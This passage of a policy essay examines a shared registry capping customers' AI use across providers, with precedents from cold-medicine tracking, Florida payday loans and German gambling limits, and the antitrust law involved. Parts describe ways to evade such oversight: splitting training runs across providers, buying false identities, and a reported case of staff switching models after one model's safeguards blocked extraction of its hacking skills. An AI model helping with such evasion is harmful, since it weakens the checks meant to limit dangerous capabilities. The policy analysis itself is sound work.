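A customer who rents chips can divide the work among several companies, so that each sees only part of it. How well this works depends mainly on how often the parts have to communicate.

Customers can easily split ordinary use of a finished model across accounts and providers. Each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have gone through a different account, with no data passing between accounts. Even a long agent task can be split, because it leaves a record in text and files that the customer can move to another provider before the agent continues.

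Training is harder to split between sites because all the chips have to keep improving the same model. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. A full copy of the changes is 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send from one site to another over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites must exchange changes after each one, the chips spend 94 per cent of their time waiting.

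The customer can reduce this delay by letting each site train separately for a while. If the sites share their changes to the model only every 500 steps, the same transfer takes up about 3 per cent of the total time. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that training small language models this way on eight groups of chips worked as well as the usual method, with 500 times less communication.

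The start-up Prime Intellect tried a similar approach at a larger scale in 2024. Thirty independent providers contributed computing power to train its INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (words and parts of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed roughly 6 × 10²² operations, about 1/170 of the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold. The run shows that a developer can spread training over many providers, but not that the method works as well for the largest models.

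In 2025 the company used scattered computers again, this time for reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers and learns from those that score well. Producing the answers is ordinary use of the model, which different sites can do separately. As developers put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, more of training becomes easy to split.

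Heim and colleagues listed evasion among the unsolved problems in identifying large training runs from billing and technical data. Splitting a run across several companies makes it harder to identify because each company sees only part of the workload.

One operator supplying computing power at the US threshold of 12 million TPP, with chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would need almost 13 months to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations. Five operators could complete it in three months if splitting the run caused no delay. Communication losses would increase the number of operators needed, but a developer with enough money could rent from a few more. The operators could see the size of the whole run only by pooling their counts of chip-hours, and they would still have to recognise that their five customers were the same company.

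### Supply outside the registry

The share of sales that participating providers make can overstate a cap's coverage. Suppose they make 80 per cent of all sales. A customer who wants 5,000 units can still buy 100 from them and 4,900 from an outside provider. If the outside provider's model is good enough for the task, the cap has no effect on this customer beyond the inconvenience of switching.

Coverage should therefore refer to a particular task and level of performance. Coverage for a difficult network attack is complete if every provider whose model can carry it out takes part, even if hundreds of providers of weaker models do not. A single outside provider with a comparable model and spare chips would make the limit much less effective.

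Routing marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to models from many developers, could help measure how readily customers switch. But their users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they may switch faster than a bank or hospital would.

Customers move when one provider becomes harder to use. According to Anthropic, Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. When Fable's safeguards frustrated the attempt, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another US developer's leading model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. A cap that only some developers enforced would probably push customers towards the others in a similar way.

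Chinese providers are unlikely to join a registry run from Washington. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP. Chinese models already have Western customers, partly because they cost less. The ministry cited an appeal from nearly 200 American start-ups that did not want to lose access to Chinese open models. Heim and colleagues considered adoption by many countries essential to their scheme, since AI work would otherwise move to places with looser rules.

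Open-weight models are a more permanent gap, because neither the developer nor the registry can withdraw a copy that a customer has downloaded. The customer still needs chips to run the model, and the registry can count the chip-hours if the customer rents those chips from a participating company.

If the customer owns the chips, there is no seller to report the use. One server with eight H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could process about 41 billion tokens a month with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Even if memory limits made it ten times slower, it would process about 4 billion, or 40 times a monthly cap of 100 million.

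Records of chip sales could identify owners of large numbers of chips. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight should cover companies that supply their own computing power, so that a developer can't escape it by calling the use internal. Such oversight might work for a few dozen very large owners, but inspecting every business that owns a single server would be far more work, and one server is enough for a lot of ordinary AI use.

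### The few months before open models catch up

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. This gives a rough idea of how long a cap on a new model can matter before a customer who has reached it can do similar work with an open model. The gap probably differs between tasks, and an open model that matches a closed one on a general test may still be worse at hacking.

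With a monthly cap of 100 million tokens, an attacker could make four full attempts at AISI's simulated network attack in the four months before a comparable open model appeared. Someone who wanted to make 100 attempts would have to wait for the open model. Software companies could use that time to look for and fix flaws, provided they had a larger allowance than the attacker. Each new closed model that moved ahead would start another four-month wait.

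The attacker could shorten the wait by buying false identities. To make 100 attempts in four months, it would need 25 allowances a month, so it would have to buy 24 identities. At $20 each, they would cost $480, which is trivial for anyone who could afford the tokens. At $2,000 each, they would cost $48,000, which would deter some criminals but not a government. A cap therefore causes little delay unless providers first make false identities expensive.

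Providers would also have to enforce the cap on a new model from the day they release it. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If a registry needed a month to test a model and give it a weight, a copier could collect millions of exchanges during that month. Even a short delay could matter, because Anthropic says its own research achieved large gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

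A cap that slowed distillation might also widen the four-month gap. Anthropic claims that its Chinese rivals' rapid progress depends in significant part on what they extract from American models, while China's government credits the companies' own research. Nobody has published a measurement that settles how much wider the gap would be without distillation.

Stricter limits on who can use a model may protect it better than limits on how much each customer can use it. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had kept from the general public. Anthropic may have missed some attempts, and copiers may have chosen the public models because they were easier to reach. But to use either restricted model, a copier would have had to get Anthropic's approval, or deceive or steal access from one of the few organisations that had it, which is much harder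 than opening another 20,000 accounts.

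## What cross-seller limits achieved in medicine sales, lending and gambling

Some pharmacies, payday lenders and gambling sites already check a shared record of what a customer has bought from their competitors before each sale. A shared AI cap would require AI providers to do the same. The United States' limit on cold medicine is the closest parallel because it protects people other than the buyer, while Florida's limit on payday loans and Germany's limit on gambling deposits mainly protect the customer.

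### Nine grams of cold medicine a month

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, is also the main ingredient in the methamphetamine that small illegal laboratories make in the United States. In 2004, police reported over 24,000 lab incidents, including dump sites and seized equipment as well as working labs. Oklahoma restricted retail sales of pseudoephedrine that year, over 30 other states followed, and Congress passed a national limit in 2006. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined the results in *Drug Control* (2013).

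A customer may buy 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams in 30 days, however many shops they visit. Shops keep the medicine behind the counter, check the buyer's identity and log each sale. Some states are stricter. Kentucky allows 7.2 grams in 30 days and 24 grams in a year, according to *2014 Follow-up Report* (Mattson, 2014), written for Tennessee's legislators. Someone who bought the monthly maximum would reach Kentucky's yearly limit in the fourth month, but someone treating one bad cold would not reach it. An AI cap could also combine monthly and yearly limits, so that a firm could have one busy month but not a whole year at that level.

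A paper log covers only one shop. If a customer bought 9 grams at each of five pharmacies, the police could find out only by collecting and comparing the five logs. The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx) connects the logs electronically. The pharmacist enters the buyer's identity details and the amount, and the system adds up that person's purchases in every state that uses it. If the sale would exceed a limit, a warning appears at once and the pharmacist has to refuse. A shop worker who reasonably fears immediate physical harm may override the warning, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Washington State Methamphetamine Precursor Electronic Tracking System*.

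The National Association of Drug Diversion Investigators (NADDI), a non-profit, runs the exchange. The technology company Appriss developed it and the medicine's manufacturers pay for it, according to NADDI's *National Precursor Log Exchange*. Pharmacies use it for free. GAO warned that the manufacturers might not keep paying, although they have a commercial reason to support a system that lets people buy their products without a prescription.

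NADDI lists 33 states that use the exchange to comply with their own laws. Equifax, which offers the exchange to states, counts 38 and estimates that the exchange tracks 80 per cent of pseudoephedrine sales in the country.

In 2011 the exchange recorded 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked another 435,406, according to GAO, or about 2.7 per cent of attempts. Some of the blocked buyers were under the limit but were too young or had been convicted of making methamphetamine. In 2017 the exchange blocked the sale of nearly 1.8 million boxes, according to NADDI (2018).

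These counts show that pharmacies can total purchases and refuse a sale while the customer waits, but not how much medicine the system kept from methamphetamine makers, since a refused buyer can send a friend and a buyer who expects a refusal may never try. Refusals fell in Western Australia after pharmacies there had to record sales in real time. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* suggests that illicit buyers may have stayed away for fear of arrest, and that people with colds may have switched to other remedies.

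### Lab numbers in the states that tracked sales

The sales restrictions seem to have worked well at first. Lab incidents fell from over 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, and officials told GAO that the restrictions were the main cause. Most states still used separate logs at the time, so a shared total contributed little to this early success.

Incidents then rose again, including in the states with electronic tracking, and reached over 15,000 nationally in 2010. In the three states that had used tracking the longest, incidents grew between 2007 and 2011 from 310 to 1,758 in Kentucky, from 114 to 1,006 in Oklahoma and from 603 to 2,326 in Tennessee. GAO concluded that electronic tracking helped to enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of labs.

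Officials gave two reasons for the rise. Methamphetamine makers had found a simpler method that needed less pseudoephedrine, so each gram sold could do more harm. They had also begun recruiting other people to buy it for them.

GAO's figures for three states can't rule out that tracking prevented an even larger rise. Mattson compared more states, including some that did not track sales.

| State | Sales control | Change in lab incidents, 2010 to 2012 |
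|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Tracking since 2008; stricter rules on buyers from 2011 | −86% |
| Alabama | Tracking since 2011 | −58% |
| Florida | Tracking since 2011 | −37% |
| Tennessee | Tracking since 2005; NPLEx from 2012 | −20% |
| Missouri | Tracking since 2011 | +1% |
| Indiana | Tracking since 2012 | +35% |
| Illinois | Tracking since 2010 | +72% |
| Mississippi | Prescription required from 2010 | −73% |
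| Ohio | No statewide tracking | +85% |

Mattson called the effect of the controls inconclusive, and the results for the tracking states vary too much to support a firmer conclusion. A year earlier, the Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury (2013) found no difference in trend between four states with several years of tracking and other states with many labs. The lab counts are also unreliable because federal money for cleaning up labs ran out for most of 2011, which gave police less reason to report the labs they found.

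Arkansas had the largest fall, but it had restricted who could buy the medicine as well as counting purchases. From 2011, buyers without a prescription needed an Arkansas or active military identity card, and the pharmacist had to judge whether they had a genuine medical need. Some large retailers, including Walmart, stopped selling the medicine there without a prescription.

### Eight buyers and seventy identities

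Police call the use of recruited buyers "smurfing". Each buyer stays within the limit, so NPLEx does not block the sales, and an organiser collects the boxes. According to GAO, the recruits included students, homeless people and the elderly, and some organisers sold to brokers who supplied large Mexican trafficking groups.

Other buyers used false documents. In 2012, police in Tennessee stopped a car and uncovered a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs. They had bought over 664 grams in nine months, and the tracking system had blocked only one purchase, of 2.4 grams.

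That comes to about 9.5 grams per ID, or roughly one month's allowance. Eight people who bought the maximum in their own names for nine months would have got 648 grams, nearly as much. The false IDs therefore added little to what the group could buy. The group probably used them to keep any one name from appearing at the limit month after month, which would have attracted the police. An AI registry that flagged only customers who stay at the cap could miss a group that rotates accounts this way.

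The trade also shows how much an extra identity costs, which determines whether evasion is profitable. Methamphetamine makers and brokers paid $30 to $100 for a box that cost $7 or less in a pharmacy. The average box in the 2011 data held just under 2 grams, so a monthly allowance covers about four boxes, and a buyer who resold all four would make roughly $90 to $370 a month. Organisers paid this markup because the drug was worth much more. A company that wants to copy a leading AI model could easily pay as much for each borrowed account.

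Blocking sales also deprived the police of a source of evidence. Tennessee and Indiana had earlier used systems that recorded sales over the limit but did not block them, and exceeding the limit was a crime that could justify a search warrant. After NPLEx began blocking these sales, officers told GAO they found it harder to identify suspects. Smurfs also filled the records with false names, so prosecutors wanted eyewitnesses before they brought charges.

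An AI registry would have to make the same choice. Refusing a customer prevents the extra use, but it also shows them where the limit is and when to open another account. A provider that quietly lets a suspicious customer continue for a few days may find the whole network. This would be risky with a model that can cause serious harm, but it might be worthwhile when the suspected misuse is distillation, because a few more answers do little damage.

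### Oregon and Mississippi require a prescription

Oregon began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in July 2006, and Mississippi did so in July 2010. The law did not limit how much a doctor could prescribe, so these states replaced a cap with a doctor's approval of each customer.

Lab incidents in Mississippi fell by 66 per cent from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. In theory, an organiser could smurf by sending recruits to several doctors, but police in both states told GAO they knew of no lab supplied through forged prescriptions, improper prescribing or patients who went from doctor to doctor.

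There is reason to doubt that Oregon's prescription rule caused the fall in lab incidents. GAO's statistical model linked the rule to a drop of over 90 per cent in the incident rate, but two academic studies had not found such an effect. Oregon's incidents had already fallen by nearly 63 per cent before the rule began. Between 2005 and 2011, incidents also fell in every neighbouring state, including by 76 per cent in California and 94 per cent in Washington, though none of these states required a prescription.

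The best evidence comes from Mississippi, which made methamphetamine precursors available only by prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi’s prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, built a comparison state, a "synthetic" Mississippi, to estimate what would have happened without the law. They estimated that the law removed 2,291 small labs in two years, a 65 per cent reduction, but found no evidence that it changed the price of methamphetamine. Production may have moved out of the state, so they did not expect the law to affect drug use much.

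GAO cited a Drug Enforcement Administration estimate that Mexican trafficking organisations produced about 80 per cent of the methamphetamine consumed in the United States. Fewer local labs still meant fewer fires, poisoned homes and injured children. Controlling one source of a product can prevent the harms specific to that source even if the product remains easy to buy.

The prescription rule also burdened ordinary customers considerably. Recorded sales in Mississippi, which exclude Walmart's, fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, and many of the people who stopped buying presumably just had colds. Others bought in neighbouring states, where NPLEx recorded over 172,000 purchases by people with Mississippi IDs. Alabama and Arkansas responded by requiring Mississippi residents to have a prescription.

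Both states have since dropped their prescription requirements. Mississippi passed its change in 2021, according to a legislator quoted by Jefferson Public Radio (2021). Oregon's *HB 2648* replaced prescriptions with a quantity limit and electronic tracking from January 2022. Legislators can choose a weaker control if a stricter one inconveniences enough voters.

Restrictions on supply can also cause unintended harm. d'Este (2021), in *Breaking the Crystal Methamphetamine Economy*, found that American limits on pseudoephedrine raised property and violent crime by about 3 to 4 per cent for up to seven months, most clearly in counties where methamphetamine labs had operated. The paper covers restrictions on access in general, so it can't show what sharing customers' totals between sellers adds.

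### One payday loan at a time in Florida

A payday loan is a small, expensive advance that the borrower usually repays within weeks. In Florida, the borrower writes a cheque that the lender agrees not to cash until a set date. State law allows a person only one such loan at a time across all lenders in the state, and the person must wait 24 hours after closing it before taking another. The law caps loans at $500 if repaid in a single payment and $1,000 if repaid in instalments (Florida Senate, *Requirements for deferred presentment transactions*, 2024).

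Before making a loan, every lender must check a state database and enter the new loan in it. The entry includes the borrower's name, address, driving licence number and social security number, or a work permit number if they have no social security number. The borrower also signs a statement that they have no other loan. Florida's Office of Financial Regulation is responsible for the database, which Veritec Solutions supplies. Lenders can be charged up to $1 for each loan with a single repayment.

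Florida's check is simpler than an AI registry's would be. The lender only has to find out whether a loan is open, not add up amounts, and the social security number makes most matching exact. Nominees are also less of a threat, because anyone who borrows for a friend owes the money if the friend doesn't repay, while someone who lends out a prepaid AI account takes on no debt.

The law also deals with practical problems that an AI registry would share. A lender that relies on the database is not liable if the information is wrong. A lender that goes out of business must settle its open entries with the state. If it doesn't, the state must release them, because they would otherwise stop its former customers from borrowing elsewhere. An AI provider that failed would likewise leave behind reserved units, and the registry would need the power to release them.

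Florida's limit is weak because it counts only the loans a person has at one time. Someone who borrows $500 for two weeks, repays it and waits a day before borrowing again can take out 24 loans a year, totalling $12,000, without ever having two at once. At the legal maximum of 10 per cent a loan, they would pay $1,200 in fees, plus any charge for verification, and might still be short of the same $500 at the end of the year.

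The Center for Responsible Lending (2016), which campaigns against such loans, concluded from years of the regulator's data that the law gives borrowers no relief from a cycle of debt. The arithmetic supports the group's main point, since a borrower can follow every rule and still be in debt nearly all year.

A limit on how many AI agents a customer may run at once would have the same gap. A hundred agents running nonstop would work 876,000 hours a year, about as many as 450 full-time employees. A cap meant to restrict total work would also have to count hours.

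The database also covers only the lenders who report to it. If someone borrows from an unlicensed lender online, the next Florida lender will find no open loan and may lawfully lend another $500. The state therefore can't use its records to measure how much borrowing has moved to unlicensed lenders.

### Germany's €1,000 deposit limit

Germany banned nearly all online gambling until July 2021, when a treaty between its states legalised it for licensed operators. The states hoped to draw players away from the black market, according to a question to the regional government published by the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz (2025). In return, the licensed sites had to protect players, partly through a limit on each player's total deposits across all the sites.

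Players must choose a monthly limit when they register, or keep the one they already have. The limit normally may not exceed €1,000, according to the treaty text in Gesetze Bayern's *GlüStV 2021* (2021), so many players may have chosen a lower one. A business might welcome the same option in an AI registry, since a low limit across all providers would reduce its bill if someone stole its credentials.

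The joint gambling authority of the German states (GGL) runs the central system, LUGAS. Operators create a record for each player and report every attempted deposit before completing it (Buchholz, 2022). The system checks the deposit against the player's limit. A player with a €1,000 limit who has deposited €600 at one site and €300 at another can deposit only €100 at a third.

Operators use a second file to stop people from playing at more than one site at a time. When a player starts at one site, the operator marks them as active, and other operators must not let them play until they finish. The rule suits gambling because people have little need to play at two sites at once. It would not suit AI, where a company may have hundreds of programs using several providers at the same time.

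Operators pay 0.389 cents per query, according to GGL's *Preisliste Zentraldateien LUGAS* (2023). At that price, an AI provider that sent one query for each million tokens it reserved would pay about 39 cents to let a customer use 100 million. If it sent a query for every request of 10,000 tokens, it would pay about €39.

The limit was still €1,000 in July 2026, when GGL planned to expand the system with the public IT company Dataport, according to SBC News' *GGL plans for LUGAS expansion as lead evidence provider of German gambling* (2026).

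### Exceptions worth ten times the limit

Some players can deposit much more. GGL's *Entscheidungsrichtlinie zur Festsetzung eines abweichenden Höchstbetrages* (2024), a guideline that applied until the end of 2025 at the latest, let operators set a limit of up to €10,000 a month for players who showed they could afford it. Operators were not allowed to advertise these higher limits.

Under the treaty, if one site accepts weak evidence and raises a player's limit to €10,000, every other licensed site can accept that player's deposits up to the new amount. The least careful operator can therefore set a player's limit across the whole market, and each operator earns more when its customers can deposit more.

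SBC News (2025) reported that Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, accused the German states of secretly agreeing to let gambling operators use softer checks instead of strict proof of income. According to an industry article by MGT, several court cases now concern what counts as proof. An AI registry that let each provider approve larger allowances would create the same problem, especially if providers competed for the customers who wanted them.

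GGL also added a loss limit to the higher deposit limits, because deposits are a poor measure of losses. In examples from GGL (2023), a player with a deposit limit of €8,000 may lose at most 20 per cent of it, or €1,600. For a deposit limit of €2,000, 20 per cent would be €400, but the operator may allow a loss of €1,000. The regulator needed this second figure, which is closer to the harm, even though every seller counts in euros.

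### Play that the German file cannot count

LUGAS records only deposits at licensed sites. If a player reaches €1,000 and then pays €500 to an unlicensed site, the record looks the same as if they had stopped gambling for the month. A fall in recorded deposits could therefore mean less gambling or more illegal gambling.

Estimates of unlicensed play have to come from other evidence, such as surveys, web traffic and payments, and they depend heavily on what the researcher counts. If nine players each stake €100 a month at licensed sites and a tenth stakes €2,100 at an unlicensed one, the black market has 10 per cent of the players but 70 per cent of the money. Both figures are correct, but licensed operators who want looser rules have a reason to prefer the higher one, while a regulator that wants to show success has a reason to prefer the lower.

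The heaviest players' behavior is the most important measure of a deposit limit, because few other players reach the limit. The operators of an AI registry would likewise need to know where the heaviest customers buy.

### Which conditions hold for AI access

| | Cold medicine | Florida payday loans | German online gambling | AI access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Gram | One open loan | Euro deposited | Tokens, money or chip-hours, none of which measures capability well |
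| Customer | A person who shows ID | A person with a social security number or work permit | A registered player | A person or a corporate group, in any country |
| Coverage | About 80% of US sales, by Equifax's estimate | Lenders that report to the state | Licensed sites | No shared total yet |
| Substitutes | Shops in other states, imported drugs | Unlicensed lenders | Unlicensed sites | Other providers, open-weight models, the customer's own chips |

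Counting a customer's use across sellers should carry over to AI fairly easily. Pharmacies total millions of purchases a year and refuse a sale while the customer is at the counter. AI providers already meter use precisely, and they could keep the number of registry queries manageable by reserving units in blocks. The most capable models also have few sellers, whereas the medicine system has to connect pharmacies across dozens of states.

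Registries for medicine sales and gambling can add up a customer's purchases across sellers because a gram of pseudoephedrine is the same at every pharmacy and a euro is the same at every gambling site. Tokens differ from model to model, so an AI registry would have to weight each model's tokens before adding them up. Even a uniform unit can become less useful, as happened when a new production method let people make methamphetamine with less pseudoephedrine.

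All three systems also count individual people, so none needs rules for whether a subsidiary shares its parent's allowance or how to treat a company whose thousand employees use one account. Florida and Germany can require documents from people who live under their laws, while an AI provider may have customers in a hundred countries. These systems therefore provide little evidence about how well a registry could enforce a cap on corporate groups.

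A cap also works best when ordinary customers need far less than harmful ones. The average purchase in NPLEx in 2011 was about 2 grams, and the system refused fewer than 3 per cent of attempted purchases, so the limit seldom affected someone with a cold. To keep producing, a methamphetamine maker had to use other people's allowances. For many harms from AI, there is no such gap between ordinary and harmful use. Under a monthly cap of 100 million tokens, which would still permit a serious attack, the software firm with 1,000 programmers would need an exception of 2,000 times the limit, whereas Germany's usual exceptions raise its limit up to tenfold.

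Nominees are probably also cheaper to hire for AI, because they can lend out an account from home. A smurf buying medicine has to travel to several pharmacies and show a document to a person at each one.

AI providers have an advantage over pharmacists, who never learn what happens to a box of medicine after they sell it. A provider processes every request and can look for accounts that are used together. NPLEx had only names and amounts, and people defeated it by buying in their own names. A registry that also let providers share evidence of linked accounts should do better, but it would have to hold more information about customers than a simple total requires.

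Mississippi's prescription rule has stronger evidence behind it than any of the shared totals, and it worked by having someone examine each customer's need. Developers do something similar when they restrict a model to approved organisations. But a doctor usually earns nothing from the sale of the medicine, while an AI provider that approves a larger allowance gets paid for the extra use, as a German gambling site does.

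## Who could run the registry, and under what law

A registry's operator would need the power to make providers report their sales, and a legal basis for refusing customers who have broken no rule. AI companies already voluntarily warn one another about misuse through an industry body, but the body's public descriptions of this work do not mention customers' total purchases.

### What AI companies already share

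Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. The Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information voluntarily. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. It also covers dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks.

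By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum also plans a trial with developers that are not members. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, is not a member, and neither are any start-ups or smaller companies, as the legal publication Just Security points out. Developers may also brief governments on new threats, but these briefings are voluntary too, according to Frontier Model Forum (2026).

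OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to exchange information about distillation, according to an April 2026 report in the Hindustan Times that relied mainly on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies want to detect the copying and to identify and stop those responsible, but according to the sources, they share little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

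It is not publicly known whether the companies exchange customers' names. The Forum's examples of threat information include "potential threat actors", which could mean a hacking group, a rival company or the holder of a single account. The companies might instead exchange network addresses or patterns of requests, which each company could look for in its own logs. A registry could use the Forum's secure channels but would have to collect most of its data from scratch.

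### Three possible operators

A government agency, an industry body or an independent utility could run the registry. The utility would be a company or non-profit that keeps the records under public rules and does not sell AI.

| | Government agency | Industry body | Independent utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest example | The German states' gambling authority | Frontier Model Forum | The US exchange that tracks cold-medicine sales |
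| Who can compel providers to join | Legislators | Nobody | Legislators, by making its use a condition of selling AI |
| Who sees the data | The agency, its contractors and perhaps other agencies | The body's staff, and members if it separates the records poorly | The utility's staff and its auditors |
| Who could misuse it | Officials who want to watch or punish critics | Large members that want to find rivals' customers or hold back new firms | Managers who sell the data, or funders who want lax enforcement |

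A government agency could fine providers that under-report. But police and intelligence services would also find uses for a list of who buys how much AI. Officials who could set any customer's allowance to zero could cut a newspaper or an opposition party off from every participating provider at once. This would give the government a new way to weaken its opponents, even though people supported the cap partly to prevent a seizure of power.

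An industry body could start the registry without a new law, but its members would lose sales to providers that stayed out. The members would also have a reason to set a high cap or to give their best customers generous exceptions.

A utility depends on whoever pays for it. Manufacturers fund the cold-medicine exchange, and if large AI providers funded a registry in the same way, they might expect influence over it. A fee for each query, like the one German gambling operators pay, would make the utility less dependent on a few donors.

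The safest arrangement is probably one in which legislators require providers to report, a public body sets the cap and how heavily each model counts toward it, and a utility keeps the records. The officials who set the cap would not have a list of customers' names, and the utility's managers could not change anyone's allowance. Police would need a court order to see a customer's record.

No single government could regulate the whole market. The United States could regulate providers that sell there, and the European Union could do the same, but a customer who bought in both places would have a separate total in each registry unless the two operators exchanged records.

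### Why a shared cap troubles antitrust law more than a shared warning

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers without considering whether they have benefits. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", which means they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

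If Anthropic warns OpenAI about a jailbreak, both can make their models safer without limiting sales. But an agreement on the most any customer may buy from all providers combined limits output. Suppose a customer wants 300 units a month. Without a cap, five providers would compete for the whole order and might offer discounts to win it. Under a combined cap of 100 units, the customer has only a third as much business to bargain with.

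The providers would reply that the cap is for safety. The Supreme Court rejected an argument of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden engineers to discuss fees until the client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous.

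One of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that this decision may bar agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for safety. The experts were answering a question about AI companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help.

The running total raises a second problem, because rivals would be supplying current sales data to the same system. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of giving private, current prices and occupancy figures to shared pricing software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A year earlier, another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar Las Vegas case. Unlike that software, an AI registry would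 not recommend prices, but a provider could learn from it how much a customer buys from other providers.

The operator could limit this by telling the provider only whether a sale fits under the cap, and telling only the customer how many units are left. With a cap of 100 units, a provider could still work out the exact number left with seven well-chosen queries, because each answer would halve the range of possible values. To prevent this, the operator would have to tie every query to a real order and investigate providers that often cancel orders.

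### The exemptions that exist

In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advised companies that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat data were unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the advice concerned technical data, not information about prices, output or customers. The think tank FDD (2026) warns that companies could face prosecution if they share large amounts of user data to fight distillation.

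The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts the exchange of threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. But it does not permit companies to divide markets, organise boycotts or exchange customer lists, and a registry would be a customer list that also records quantities. In November 2026 business groups were still asking Congress to renew the Act, which was due to expire on 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

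Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. It would let them share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a place for it in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The Senate had not begun to debate its version of that bill by early November. Even if the exemption became law, it would not obviously let companies agree on how much to sell.

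Enforcement officials are wary of going further. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect large companies from new rivals. Some smaller technology companies share this worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. OpenAI's policy chief said the company's current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind need no exemption, but those talks don't appear to concern limits on sales.

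Providers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed plan. Just Security criticises this process as too slow for urgent threats because it often takes months, though a registry would take longer to build. A favourable letter would not stop private lawsuits. Legal 500 reports that in September 2026 subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

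There is also little general guidance. The agencies have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that they asked for comments on what should replace them. Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in June that companies need to know what security information they may share, and he asked for guidance on distillation in particular (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

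### Whether a statute would solve it

The legal publication Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect safety cooperation with a law modelled on the cybersecurity exemption. Existing safe harbours, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection to companies that agree to slow development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. They would probably give no more protection to companies that agree to cap each customer's access.

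A statute would solve most of the antitrust problem if it took the decision away from the companies. If Congress told an agency to set the cap and ordered each provider to refuse sales above it, a provider that refused a customer would be following the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. The statute should exempt from antitrust law only the reports and refusals it requires, so that providers that used the totals to agree on prices would still be breaking the law.

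Several of the Chamber's experts do not trust Congress to legislate on this subject, partly because technology may make any law it passes outdated. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the agency set the numbers and making the whole scheme expire after a few years unless Congress votes to renew it.

EU law has a closer precedent. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit production or markets, except those whose benefits reach consumers and that restrict competition no more than necessary. In *Asnef-Equifax* (C-238/05, 2006), the Court of Justice considered a register through which Spanish lenders shared information about their customers' debts. It held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not reveal which lender supplied the data, and every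 lender can use it on equal terms.

An AI registry could hide the sellers' names and admit every provider, but the market is concentrated. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, cite an estimate that in 2025 Anthropic received 40 per cent of spending on access to models through APIs, OpenAI 27 per cent, Google 21 per cent and Meta 8 per cent. Regulators measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares:

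40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 2,834

US agencies call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The Spanish lenders that shared a credit register remained free to lend to anyone on it, while a per-customer cap would remove that choice from AI providers. An EU regulation that imposed the cap would avoid this difficulty under Article 101, because the article applies only where companies have some freedom to decide. A single member state could do less, since national laws may not require companies to break EU competition rules.

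### The case for equal access

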